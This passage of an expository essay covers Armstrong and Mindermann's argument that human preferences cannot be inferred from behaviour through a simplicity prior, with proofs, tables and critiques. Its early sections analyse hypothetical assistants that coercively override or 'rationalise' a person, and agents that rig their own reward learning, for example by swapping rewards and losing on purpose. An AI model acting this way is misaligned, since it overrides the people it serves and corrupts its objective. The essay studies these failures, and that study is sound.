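The assistant therefore overrides her, even though it is 99% sure that humming is not what she wants. The gain depends on the change barely reducing the likely reward, and it disappears once that reward falls below about 4.95. If the change reduced the likely reward to zero, the new reward would have to exceed 500, which takes more than 500 steps when each step yields at most 1.

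Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with Pascal's wager, in which the promised reward for belief is so large that it outweighs the improbability of God's existence. In *Pascal's mugging in reward learning*, Armstrong notes that the result depends on which rewards the assistant may choose from. He suggests dividing each reward by its highest achievable value, though he is not sure that this always works. If the humming and likely rewards are each scaled to a maximum of 1 before they are combined, leaving her alone earns 1 and no override can earn more. But if the twisted reward is scaled as a whole, its maximum is the 10 from humming, and leaving her alone earns only half of that. Overriding her then still has the higher expected value, about 0.998 compared with 0.995 for leaving her alone.

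The assistant has a simpler reason to intervene when a person is imperfectly rational, which Armstrong describes in *Rationalising humans*. It can keep the person's own reward and make her perfectly rational in pursuing it. If the tired planner and the hand-in reward are the right account of the student, she gets 0 when left alone and 1 after the assistant makes her perfectly rational. This argument doesn't depend on an unlikely hypothesis or an enormous payoff. Armstrong and Mindermann call it the darker side of an argument by Milli and colleagues that a robot serving people's preferences should not blindly obey an irrational person.

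Armstrong and Mindermann's definition of overriding offers no protection here because it has no neutral default. Leaving the student tired has a regret of 1, so under this definition the assistant overrides her by letting her sleep. They acknowledge that their formalism does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

If the hand-in reward were all the student cared about, making her rational would be fine, as Armstrong says. Many people also care about their identity and about not being coerced, and he finds it hard to see how to write that as a reward. In the simplest case, one could subtract a penalty for being a forcibly altered person. If the penalty were 1 at each of the student's two steps, the intervention would earn 1 − 2 = −1, and the assistant would not intervene. A reader of the post agreed that an AI that understood such a preference would respect it, but worried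 that the AI would be searching for loopholes in its model of her preferences, and that her safety would depend on the search failing.

An assistant that is still learning can also interfere with what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give the example of a child who will want whichever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child asks the mother and in effect chooses the goal with the larger reward. A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions cannot change the average of the reward functions it might learn.

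An agent can still exploit an unriggable process. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, with a reward for winning. Before the flip, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. White's victory and black's are still each the goal half the time, so the average is unchanged. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition, *uninfluenceable*, under which facts outside the agent's control fix the reward and the agent can only discover them. The child example meets this condition if the parents are sure to agree on a career and the only uncertainty is which one.

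This condition would not stop the assistant that makes the student hum, because its probabilities remain 99% and 1% whatever it does. Its gain comes from the 1% hypothesis, under which changing her is worth 10. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences. Each one either tends to let the AI influence people in undesirable ways or is too averse to risk.

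## Proof that simplicity does not exclude the degenerate pairs

To discount absurd explanations of the student's behavior, an observer needs a prior over planners and rewards. A simplicity prior is the natural candidate because it requires no knowledge of psychology. It helps much less here than in other parts of machine learning, where it overcomes no-free-lunch theorems. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that adding a few lines to any program for a compatible pair turns it into a program for a degenerate pair, so the degenerate pairs are never much more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

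### Why simplicity helps elsewhere

One well-known no-free-lunch theorem concerns a learning algorithm that sees some labeled examples and has to guess the labels of the rest. If there are two possible labels and every way of assigning them is equally likely, every algorithm guesses the unseen labels correctly half the time on average. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, blame this result on the assumption that all assignments are equally likely. Under that assumption, even after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one.

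Lattimore and Hutter replace the equal weights with a simplicity prior and prove that an algorithm can then do better than guessing. Their algorithm predicts a 1 whenever every label so far has been a 1. The rule "always 1" has a short program however many examples there are, so it keeps a fixed share of the prior. A rule that gives 1 a million times and then 0 has to specify where the change comes, and its share shrinks toward zero as the run of 1s gets longer. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak" because the advantage it guarantees may be tiny.

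Real data seem to suit such a prior. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets. For most datasets, the compressed labels took up far less space than a plain list would, which almost never happens with random labels.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) for this escape from no-free-lunch theorems, but its result is mixed. That paper studies the search for the highest value of an unknown function by trying one point at a time. Under a simplicity prior, some search methods beat others, but the expected number of tries still grows in proportion to the number of points, whatever the method. This is partly because of functions that are 0 everywhere except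 at a single point. They are simple, because a program only has to give the location of that point, but trying the other points gives no clue to where it is.

So there was reason to hope that simplicity would at least partly help with planners and rewards. In the student's small task, each of the three rewards was compatible with 16 of the 64 planners, so her behavior didn't favor any reward. A simplicity prior breaks this symmetry by giving the compatible planners unequal weights, and the hope was that it would favor the intended pair.

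### Six operations on planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann start from six *basic operations*:

| Operation | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | a planner p | the pair (p, 0), where 0 is the zero reward |
| f₂ | a reward R | the pair (p_g, R), where p_g is the greedy planner |
| f₃ | a pair (p, R) | the policy p(R) |
| f₄ | a pair (p, R) | the negated pair (−p, −R) |
| f₅ | a policy π | the indifferent planner p_π |
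| f₆ | a policy π | the reward R_π |

They argue that any sensible programming language can express each of these operations briefly. The operation f₁ attaches a constant, and f₂ attaches a planner whose only instruction is to take the action with the highest immediate reward. The operation f₃ runs the planner on the reward, and f₄ inserts two minus signs. The operation f₅ wraps the policy in a function that ignores its input, and f₆ wraps it in a function that returns 1 for the action the policy takes and 0 for any other.

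Chaining these operations gives four *composite operations*, which read from right to left:

- F₁ = f₁ ∘ f₅ ∘ f₃ produces (p_π, 0).
- F₂ = f₂ ∘ f₆ ∘ f₃ produces (p_g, R_π).
- F₃ = f₄ ∘ f₂ ∘ f₆ ∘ f₃ produces (−p_g, −R_π).
- F₄ = f₄ produces (−p, −R).

Suppose the intended pair is the tired planner with the hand-in reward, and apply F₂ to it. First, f₃ runs the tired planner on the hand-in reward, which gives the student's policy, (write, rest). Then f₆ turns this policy into R_π, the drafting reward, and f₂ attaches the greedy planner.

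Nothing about her tiredness is left, because f₃ keeps only the policy. F₁, F₂ and F₃ all begin with f₃, so they produce the same three degenerate pairs from any compatible starting pair.

Armstrong used the same idea in an earlier proof, but with a fully rational planner instead of the greedy one. He observed that complexity can move between the planner and the reward without increasing the total. In (p_π, 0), the planner encodes the fact that the student writes and then rests, and the reward encodes nothing. In (p_g, R_π), the reward encodes that fact, and the planner is the same for everyone.

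### The two propositions

A language is *c-reasonable* if none of the four composites ever adds more than c bits to the complexity of a pair:

K(Fᵢ(p, R)) ≤ K(p, R) + c for every pair (p, R) and i = 1, 2, 3, 4,

where K is measured in that language. The number c cannot be negative. Applying F₄ twice gives back the original pair, so if one application makes a pair simpler, the other must make it more complex by the same amount.

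Every general-purpose language is c-reasonable for some finite c. A program for Fᵢ(p, R) can consist of a fixed program for Fᵢ followed by the shortest program for (p, R), so the extra length is the same for every pair. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives the general rule that applying a computable function f to an object adds at most K(f) bits to its complexity, up to a constant. Calling a language "reasonable" is therefore informative only when c is small.

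**Proposition 7.** In a c-reasonable language, each of the three degenerate pairs is at most c bits more complex than the simplest pair compatible with the policy.

To prove this, let m be the complexity of the simplest compatible pair, and apply F₁ to that pair. The output is (p_π, 0), and by the definition of c its complexity is at most m + c. It is also a compatible pair, so its complexity cannot be below m. The same argument with F₂ and F₃ covers the other two, so for all three

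m ≤ K(degenerate pair) ≤ m + c.

The proof does not require knowing which compatible pair is the simplest or what m is. This matters because no program can compute K in general.

**Proposition 8.** In a c-reasonable language, the complexities of any pair and its negation differ by at most c bits.

Applying F₄ to (p, R) gives (−p, −R), and applying it again gives back (p, R). The complexities of the two pairs therefore differ by at most c bits.

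These propositions don't show whether the intended pair is more complex than the degenerate pairs. Proposition 7 compares the degenerate pairs with the simplest compatible pair, so it holds whether the intended pair is the simplest one or a million bits more complex. Proposition 8 applies to the intended pair but compares it only with its own negation. Armstrong and Mindermann state separately, as Conjecture 9, that the intended pair is more complex than the degenerate ones.

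The operations also show roughly how large m is. Since f₃ extracts the policy from any compatible pair, no such pair can be simpler than the policy by more than the complexity of f₃. And since f₅ and f₁ turn the policy into (p_π, 0), that pair is only slightly more complex than the policy. So the simplest pair that fits the student's behavior takes about as many bits to describe as the behavior itself.

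Both proofs use only one property of K, that the composites add at most c. Any other penalty on complicated pairs gives the same two results if it has this property. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher who introduced a repost of Armstrong's argument, is more cautious. He finds the proof suggestive but notes that it is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every kind of regularization, meaning the penalties that machine learning uses to discourage complicated models. A penalty can avoid the result only if it is large for at least one of the composites, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue in an appendix that penalizing running time is not enough.

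### Rewards that no program can describe

The definition of a c-reasonable language refers to every pair, which makes no sense if taken literally. Armstrong and Mindermann let a reward take any real values between −1 and 1. There are uncountably many such rewards but only countably many programs, because a program is a finite string. Almost all rewards therefore have no program that outputs them, and their complexity is infinite or undefined. The version of Kolmogorov complexity in *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) applies only to sets of objects that binary programs can output, and K needs a similar restriction here.

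Allowing every reward whose values some program can calculate to any desired precision would still be too broad, because the greedy planner has to find the largest reward, and no program can always decide whether two such numbers are equal. Suppose that writing is worth exactly ½, and that resting is worth ½ if a certain computation runs forever but ½ + 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹ if it stops after n steps. A greedy planner that breaks ties in favor of writing must then determine whether the computation ever stops, which no general method can do.

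Restricting rewards to fractions solves the problem, since a program can compare two fractions exactly. Policies need no restriction, because a task with finitely many states and actions has finitely many policies. There are still uncountably many functions from fractional rewards to policies, so planners must also be restricted, and it is enough to keep only those that some program computes.

The propositions still hold under this restriction. The zero reward and R_π use only the values 0 and 1, the negative of a fraction is a fraction, and the greedy and indifferent planners are easy to compute, so the composites built from any pair in the restricted set are also in the set. The student's real reward could have no finite description, but then no simplicity prior could have given it any weight.

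A program also needs the task's sets of states and actions. In the optimization paper, Everitt and colleagues measure the complexity of a function given its domain and range, so a program receives these as input and doesn't have to specify them. If we measure the complexity of planners and rewards the same way, a single c can hold for tasks of every size.

### From bits to odds

A simplicity prior gives each pair a weight of 2 to the power −K, and these weights can serve as probabilities only if their sum is finite. It is finite in any language where no complete program is the beginning of another. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the standard proof. It treats each program as the first binary digits of numbers between 0 and 1, so a program of length l takes up an interval of width 2 to the power −l. The programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 take up ½, ¼, ⅛ and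 ⅛. Two intervals overlap only if one program begins with the other, so in such a language none overlap, and their widths add up to at most 1. Dividing every weight by the total turns the weights into probabilities without changing the odds between any two pairs.

Two pairs can have comparable complexity and very different probabilities, because a difference of c bits changes those odds by a factor of 2ᶜ. If c is 30, Proposition 7 allows a degenerate pair to be 2³⁰ (about a billion) times less probable than the simplest pair.

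What this means for the intended pair depends on how far it lies above the minimum. With c equal to 30, the propositions allow these odds between the intended pair and any one of the degenerate pairs:

| Intended pair's bits above the minimum | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | between even and about a billion to one in its favor |
| 20 | between about a million to one against it and about a thousand to one in its favor |
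| 1,000 | at least 2⁹⁷⁰ to one against it |

In the last row, a degenerate pair is at most 30 bits above the minimum, so the intended pair is at least 970 bits more complex. The number 2⁹⁷⁰ has 292 digits. Even in the first row, the intended pair need not be more probable than the others. If c were 0 and the intended pair tied for simplest, its negation and the three degenerate pairs would each have the same weight, so the intended pair's probability would be at most 20%.

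These are the odds against a pair, but an assistant needs only the reward. One reader of Armstrong's post made this point, suggesting that the intended planner could be complex while the intended reward was fairly simple. The reward does have better odds on its own. Suppose the intended pair is 1,000 bits above the minimum, m, and its reward takes 200 bits to describe. The indifferent planner fits the student's behavior with any reward, so describing it together with this reward takes about m + 200 bits. The intended reward therefore has a weight of at least about 2⁻²⁰⁰ relative to the simplest pair, compared with 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for the intended pair.

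But the reward gets that weight from a planner that produces the same behavior whatever the reward is. Any other 200-bit reward, including one that nobody has ever held, gets about as much weight in the same way. The student's behavior adds nothing to this weight, which was there before she did anything.

Under Proposition 8 with a c of 30, simplicity could still favor the intended pair over its negation by odds of a billion to one, or favor the negation by the same odds. The proposition does not determine which, and any advantage one pair has may have little to do with the person.

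Suppose each minus sign takes 8 bits in some language. The hand-in reward gives 1 for finishing the paper, so negating the tired planner and this reward adds two minus signs. The original pair is then 16 bits simpler and 65,536 times more probable. But if someone wants only to avoid touching a hot stove, the reward is −1 for touching it. The original pair has one minus sign, in the reward, and the negated pair has one, in the planner, so the two pairs are equally probable. With this prior, the observer would be confident about what people seek and undecided about what they avoid, purely because of how negative numbers are written in the language.

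### The choice of language and the size of c

Proposition 7 holds even in a language designed to favor the intended pair. Because complexity depends on the language, a designer could make the intended pair the simplest by giving it a one-symbol name. But a program for the student's policy would then also be very short, because it could use that name and run the planner on the reward. The degenerate pairs would therefore be at most c bits more complex than the intended pair. The designer would also have to know the intended pair in advance to design such a language.

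A larger lead requires a language in which some operations take long programs to express. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a universal machine built to produce strings of zeros much more rarely than other strings of the same length. On that machine, a row of zeros counts as more complex than random digits. A designer could treat degenerate pairs the same way, by requiring a million extra zeros in front of any program that outputs one. The language could still express everything, but its c would be around a million and Proposition 7 would establish almost nothing. The designer would then have built the judgment that these pairs are absurd into the language, without getting it from simplicity or from watching the student.

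Such languages are hard to exclude by a general rule. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) suggests limiting the size of the machine that interprets the language. A single bound then covers the constants for all the languages that qualify, because there are only finitely many machines below any given size. But the bound may be very large, since a small machine can count a million zeros.

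In practice, switching between ordinary languages probably changes complexity by at most a moderate constant. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov, who expected reasonable languages to agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. He thought this close enough to treat the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* as a nearly unique number.

*The Limits of Mathematics* gives some exact figures for a small version of the programming language LISP. Joining the programs for two objects takes 56 bits. A routine that reads a string with every digit doubled, so that it can tell where the string ends, takes 140 bits. A routine for a more compact scheme, which gives the string's length first, takes 441.

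Armstrong and Mindermann do not calculate c for any language. The composites need several small routines of about this kind, so in such a language a c of a few hundred bits seems more likely than 30. If c were 441, Proposition 7 would allow a degenerate pair to be about 10¹³³ times less probable than the simplest pair. If the intended pair were 1,000 bits above the minimum, a degenerate pair would still be at least 2⁵⁵⁹ times more probable than the intended one. But a gap of 300 bits would settle which was more probable only if c were smaller, such as 30. A language with built-in commands for wrapping functions and finding the largest value would have a smaller c.

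A few hundred bits are very little compared with a complete description of how a person would act in every situation, so in relative terms the degenerate pairs have close to the lowest possible complexity. But the odds depend on the difference in bits, not the ratio. Mathematicians often ignore additive constants because the quantities they study keep growing. Lattimore and Hutter, for example, find that the choice of language can matter a good deal in a classification problem with 16 examples, but expect this effect to disappear with more than a thousand.

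More data won't help in the same way here. A longer record of the student makes her policy more complex and raises m, but the degenerate pairs stay within c bits of m. If they start out 30 bits more complex than the simplest pair, nothing guarantees that this gap will ever grow or close.

Everitt and colleagues warn against overstating the importance of a similar constant in their work on optimization. Their bound on a search method's performance includes a factor that may be around 2⁻¹⁰⁰ if the method takes 100 bits to describe, and they consider the bound mainly of theoretical importance. The same caution applies to using Proposition 7 to claim that degenerate pairs are probable. It guarantees them at least 2⁻ᶜ times the simplest pair's weight, which may be very small.

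### A reviewer's objection to the constant

The version that Armstrong and Mindermann submitted to NeurIPS claimed more than the published one, and one reviewer objected to how the proof handled its constant. That version used a single constant, C, at least as large as the complexity of each of several steps, including describing the greedy planner, combining a planner with a reward, turning the policy into R_π and negating a pair. The negated pair needs all four steps and the other two degenerate pairs need fewer, so each of the three has a complexity of at most K(π) + 4C.

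Armstrong and Mindermann then tried to prove that the intended pair lies above this level. Their function B compares, in each state, the reward of the action the agent takes with the highest immediate reward available. For (p_π, 0) and (p_g, R_π), B is 0 everywhere, and for (−p_g, −R_π) it is −1 everywhere. For the tired student with the hand-in reward, B is 0 in Early, where both actions earn nothing, and −1 in Drafted, where she rests and forgoes a reward of 1. A real person forgoes immediate rewards in a great many situations, sometimes by mistake and sometimes as part of a longer plan, and B would record all of these.

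The proof assumed that, for the intended pair, describing the policy and B together takes over 5C bits more than describing the policy alone. A program for the pair can produce both with at most C extra bits. The intended pair must therefore have a complexity of more than

K(π) + 5C − C = K(π) + 4C,

which puts it above all three degenerate pairs.

The reviewer thought this was a strong assumption that the paper had not justified, and that the factor of 5 looked contrived to make the proof work. The assumption also gets stronger as C grows, and C might be large because it has to satisfy several inequalities at once. B would have to add more than 150 bits to the description of the policy if C is 30, and more than 2,205 if C is 441.

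A companion theorem placed the degenerate pairs among the simplest fraction of any large enough set of compatible pairs. The reviewer similarly objected that the number of simpler pairs could still be exponential in C, and asked for an upper bound on C to make both results meaningful.

Even so, the reviewer expected the central claim to hold and thought the informal argument for it made sense. After Armstrong and Mindermann replied, the reviewer was convinced by their explanation of why B should be complex. The explanation made the assumption more plausible but did not prove it.

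The published version drops the 5C assumption and defines c as a limit on what the composites can add, so both propositions follow almost directly from the definition. But Armstrong and Mindermann replace the theorem that the intended pair is more complex with Conjecture 9, which they support with informal arguments. They still don't give a numerical bound on c, so the reviewer's request remains unanswered, but the bound matters less now. If C was large, the old assumption might have been false, and the theorem would then not have applied to the intended pair. A large c weakens Propositions 7 and 8 without making them false.

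## Arguments over whether the intended pair is more complex

Propositions 7 and 8 leave open how much more complex the intended pair is than the simplest compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann expect a large difference. They conjecture (Conjecture 9) that, for any human policy and any reasonable language, the complexity of a reasonable pair compatible with that policy is not close to the minimum.

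This is a conjecture partly because a "reasonable" pair is one that agrees with human judgments about rationality, and nobody has written those judgments down in a form that a program could check. Armstrong and Mindermann think that anyone who did would probably have solved the original problem too, because an algorithm could then use the definition to find a reward and maximize it. They therefore argue for the conjecture informally.

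### The conjecture in bits

A standard theorem, the *chain rule* for Kolmogorov complexity, gives the conjecture a more exact form. Write x* for the shortest program that outputs x, and K(y | x*) for the length of the shortest program that outputs y when it receives x* as input. Then

K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x*) + O(1),

where O(1) stands for an error that never exceeds some constant, whatever x and y are. Describing two objects takes as many bits as describing the first and then explaining how to get the second from it.

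Let x be the policy π and y the intended pair (p, R). Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so a program that outputs the pair needs only a short addition to output the policy too. K(π, (p, R)) is therefore the same as K(p, R) up to a constant, and the chain rule becomes

K(p, R) − K(π) = K((p, R) | π*) + O(1).

The left side is how much more complex the intended pair is than the policy. Since the simplest compatible pair is about as complex as the policy, this is also roughly how much more complex the intended pair is than the simplest compatible one. The right side is the number of bits someone would need to find the intended pair, given the shortest program for the person's behavior.

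A program for the pair can consist of π* followed by instructions for finding the pair, so the excess is at most the length of the shortest such instructions. The excess also can't be much less than this. Suppose that the shortest program for the pair is d bits longer than π*. Adding a short routine that runs the planner on the reward turns it into a program for the policy. The policy has at most a constant times 2ᵈ programs within d bits of the shortest. Someone with π* and unlimited time could list them all, and would then need only about d bits to say which one contains the pair.

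The fact that the pair determines the policy, but not vice versa, doesn't imply that the pair is more complex. For example, the 846-digit number 7¹⁰⁰⁰ also equals 49⁵⁰⁰, so the number alone doesn't reveal which base and exponent someone had in mind. Yet either choice takes very few bits to write down. If someone instead splits the number into two parts that add up to it, choosing the first part at random, the parts also determine the number, but describing them takes about 2,800 extra bits. Conjecture 9 is true if finding the intended pair is like finding the random parts rather than the base and exponent.

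Defenders of the conjecture have to show that no short program, however long it runs, can turn π* into a pair that people would accept, and opponents have to show that such a program exists. "Short" has to allow for the constants, which may come to a few hundred bits, so an excess of fifty bits would not mean much either way.

### How much information a bias carries

Armstrong and Mindermann argue first that any reasonable pair is more complex than it seems, because it has to describe human biases exactly. Their example is *anchoring*, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence people's estimates. In the experiment they refer to, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (*Coherent Arbitrariness*, 2003) showed six products to 55 business students. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the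 most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so they had a reason to be honest.

The students with the highest digits offered two to three and a half times as much as those with the lowest:

| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth of digits | Average offer, highest fifth of digits | Ratio | Correlation between digits and offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 3.0 | 0.42 |
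| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 3.5 | 0.52 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 3.2 | 0.33 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 3.2 | 0.33 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | 2.3 | 0.32 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 2.2 | 0.42 |

Armstrong and Mindermann ask why the bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, why it has these exact sizes, and whether anyone could measure it for a single person. The first question may have no answer, because the difference may not be real. The correlation is higher for chocolate, but the ratio is lower. With only 55 students, the true correlation for chocolate could easily be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.62, a range that includes the figure for wine. The other two questions don't depend on this comparison. A complete account of one person has to specify how much every irrelevant number affects her, for every product.

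A planner and a reward together imply a regret for every state. For a real person, these regrets would fill a vast table, but for the degenerate pairs they are trivial. The regret is 0 everywhere for the indifferent planner with the zero reward and for the greedy planner with R_π. It is 1 per step for the negated greedy planner with −R_π (the paper's footnote incorrectly gives −1).

Armstrong and Mindermann compare judging irrationality to social skills, which feel simple to people but are very hard to program. This is an instance of Moravec's paradox.

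The intended pair is therefore likely to be complex, but the policy is complex too, and it already contains most of the same information. A shopper's policy includes what she would offer for a keyboard after thinking of any given number. Suppose she would offer $16 after thinking of 12 and $56 after thinking of 93. Her policy includes both offers and leaves out only how much the keyboard is worth to her.

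A short rule might give that verdict, such as taking the average of her offers over all two-digit numbers, or taking the offer she would make with no number in mind. In a second experiment, Ariely and colleagues asked 132 people how much they would have to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those who had first considered hearing it for 10 cents asked for about 40 cents on average, and those who had first considered 50 cents asked for about 60. People who had seen no price asked for about 44 cents, which would be the true value under the second rule.

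Either rule takes a line or two of code and covers every product. Choosing among eight such rules would add three bits. Ariely and colleagues doubt that there is a true value to recover. They think that people start with a range of acceptable prices, make a partly arbitrary first choice within it, and then keep later choices consistent with the first. For example, over 95% of the business students valued the keyboard above the trackball, even though their digits strongly influenced both prices. But the conjecture is about which pairs people would accept. If they accepted the results of a short rule, anchoring would add very little to the excess, even if there were no true value for the rule to recover.

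### Disagreement about what counts as a mistake

The second argument is about what has to be added to the policy, since the size of the excess depends on it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that someone who knows a person's whole policy still has to make many choices about how to interpret it, and that these choices could have gone differently. As evidence, they cite studies in which people disagree about rationality with other cultures, with each other and with themselves.

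One of these studies uses a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In one version, a person chooses between a safer lottery and a riskier one, each with 100 tickets. Both pay the same prize on tickets 26 to 100 and differ only on the first 25. The person then chooses again, with only the shared prize changed. According to the *sure-thing principle*, a prize that is the same either way should not affect the decision, so someone who takes the safer lottery the first time should take it again. Allais thought it reasonable to take the safer lottery in the first choice and the riskier one in the second.

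Slovic and Tversky (1974) gave 29 people hypothetical choices of this kind, then showed each person an argument for behaving the other way and let them choose again. Violating the principle remained the most common pattern. The sample was small and no money was at stake, but researchers at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. Of the 60 who violated the principle at first, 32 followed it after reading the argument in its favor. Of the 87 who followed it at first, 31 switched to Allais's pattern after reading the argument for that pattern, and two violated the principle in the opposite way. The total number who followed it went from 87 to 86.

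Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) got a result more favorable to the sure-thing principle by first asking people which rules they wanted their choices to follow. 83% wanted to follow the principle, and three quarters of that group then broke it. When shown the conflict, 34% of those who had broken it changed their choices, and 16% gave up the principle.

People disagree about whether Allais's pattern is a mistake, but a yes-or-no disagreement adds at most one bit. An excess of several hundred bits would require several hundred such disagreements, none of them predictable from the others or from the policy. Many may be predictable, because a policy covers every situation, including those in which the person hears an argument against what she has just done. For example, one rule counts a choice as a mistake if the person would give it up after hearing the case against it. This rule separates the 32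 people who came to accept the sure-thing principle from the 28 who did not, using only their policies.

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) developed a practical procedure for separating preferences from mistakes. They record participants' initial choices between gambles and then confront the participants with those choices.

The Osnabrück results show a weakness in the rule. Arguments moved people in both directions, so for someone who agrees with whatever she heard last, the verdict depends on the order of the arguments. Each participant read only one argument, so we don't know how common such people are. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite Schuman and Ludwig (1983) for evidence that the order of questions affects how people assess their own values. They conclude that we cannot simply use a person's own account of her rationality. Specifying a fixed order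 of questions would take few bits, but people might not accept the answers it produced.

People also tend to see biases in others more readily than in themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work on this *bias blind spot* by Scopelliti and colleagues (2015). A rule that relied on the student's opinion of herself would probably find too few mistakes, and correcting for this would make the rule longer. The blind spot is therefore a reason to expect a larger excess, but we can't tell from it how much larger.

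The cross-cultural evidence comes from Miller (1984), who compared how Americans and Indians of different ages explained the same behavior. Their explanations differed systematically, which Miller attributed to different cultural conceptions of the person rather than to differences in experience or information. Someone judging the student would have to choose one culture's standards, but could do so once for all of her actions. If the right standards are those of her own culture, her policy already contains a great deal of evidence about them, such as how she would explain other people's behavior.

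Variety among judges supports Conjecture 9 less than it seems to. The conjecture concerns every reasonable pair, so a single simple one would refute it. If judges would accept a thousand different pairs, at least one of them must take about ten bits to find, because there are too few shorter programs to produce them all, but the simplest might take almost none.

One reviewer of the submission complained that Armstrong and Mindermann made strong claims about human behavior with no experimental support. The studies they cite observed people, but none measured how much information a judgment of irrationality adds to a policy.

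### The failure to find a method

Armstrong and Mindermann's last argument is that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to get from behavior to a planner and a reward. They consider this failure "indicative", though not a proof. They mention reflective equilibrium, a method associated with John Rawls in which people adjust their principles and particular judgments until the two agree, but find it and similar proposals too vague and disputed to use. Revealed preference is explicit enough, but taken literally it implies that anyone who fails to reach an achievable goal wanted to fail.

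The lack of a practical method for recovering the intended pair from behavior is only weak evidence for the conjecture that the pair is more complex. Economists and psychologists work from small samples of behavior and need methods they can carry out. A program that counts against the conjecture would receive a complete description of the person's behavior in every possible situation, and could run for longer than the age of the universe. Nobody has ever attempted the task under those conditions.

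The conjecture may also be impossible to prove. The argument that no program can compute K also shows that any fixed set of axioms has a limit on how complex it can prove a particular object to be. If the axioms could prove more, a short program could search through all the proofs and print the first object proven to exceed the limit, which would make that object simple. The same holds for K((p, R) | π*). An excess of a million bits could be real but impossible to prove for any particular person. Disproving the conjecture would be easier in principle, since one short program that produced acceptable pairs would be enough.

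Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of *normative assumptions*, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, will be enough to infer the rest from data. If such a set did pick out the intended pair, the pair's excess complexity could be no greater than the length of the set. This hope is compatible with the conjecture. If the necessary assumptions filled one page of English, which contains a few thousand bits, the simplicity prior would overwhelmingly favor the degenerate pairs, but someone could still write the assumptions down in an afternoon.

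In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong suggests that they might be shorter still. An AI that already understood human concepts might need only an instruction to read a collection of psychology research and treat it as roughly true. The collection contains the missing information, so the short instruction would not refute the conjecture.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, thinks these arguments prove too much, because they would apply equally to physics. Let C be the initial conditions of the universe and L the laws of nature, a function that determines everything that happens afterward. Then L(C) = E, where E is the complete history of events. As with planners and rewards, we can build absurd pairs from E. One pair has an empty void as the initial conditions and a law that E then happens. Another has E itself as the initial conditions and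 a law that does nothing. Neither pair is much more complex than the simplest pair that produces E.

Similar arguments to those for Conjecture 9 can be made about the laws of nature. The true laws and initial conditions are complicated. They contain information that the history of events lacks, and physicists have looked for them for centuries without complete success. If these points were enough to discredit Occam's razor, we could not rely on it to find the laws of nature. Kokotajlo expects most philosophers of science to be unimpressed by this reasoning, including those who agree with the conclusion.

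He then states the rival claim, which he calls the *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis*, that nothing produces the policy more simply than the intended pair does. In terms of the chain rule, this means that K((p, R) | π*) is close to zero. The hypothesis is consistent with Proposition 7. Each degenerate pair contains the policy, so if the shortest program for the policy runs the intended planner on the intended reward, each degenerate pair also contains the intended pair and is slightly more complex.

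Suppose the student faces hundreds of deadlines over several years, and the shortest program for all her behavior has one part that ranks outcomes by whether she hands in the work and another that makes her rest after a long day. Finding the intended pair would then only require marking where each part begins and ends. If the program is a million bits long, each mark takes about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

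Kokotajlo answers the three arguments in turn. The intended pair can be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate the policy, since a "massive messy neural net" in a varied world will produce complex behavior. This reply is good by the chain rule, because the excess is a difference between two numbers, which can be small even when both numbers are large.

He replies to the second argument that the pair isn't more complex just because it contains more information than the policy. Every way of generating a policy, including the simplest, contains more information than the policy itself. This is right as a general point, as the example of 7¹⁰⁰⁰ shows. But the choices Armstrong and Mindermann describe could still be hard to recover from behavior, in which case they would add to the excess.

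He replied to the third argument that physicists haven't fully succeeded either, and that they also rely on intuition instead of testing every theory in order of length. Armstrong objected that every physical theory he knows clearly separates laws from initial conditions. No theory of human behavior separates wants from errors as clearly, so past failure is somewhat stronger evidence in psychology than in physics.

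### The bias function and the compressed files

Armstrong's main reply relied on what he calls the bias function, which gives the size of the person's error in every state. Unlike the degenerate pairs, the intended pair contains the information that anchoring is a bias and that paying more for better chocolate is not. One can compute both the policy and a complicated bias function from the intended pair, so that pair must be at least as complex as the two together.

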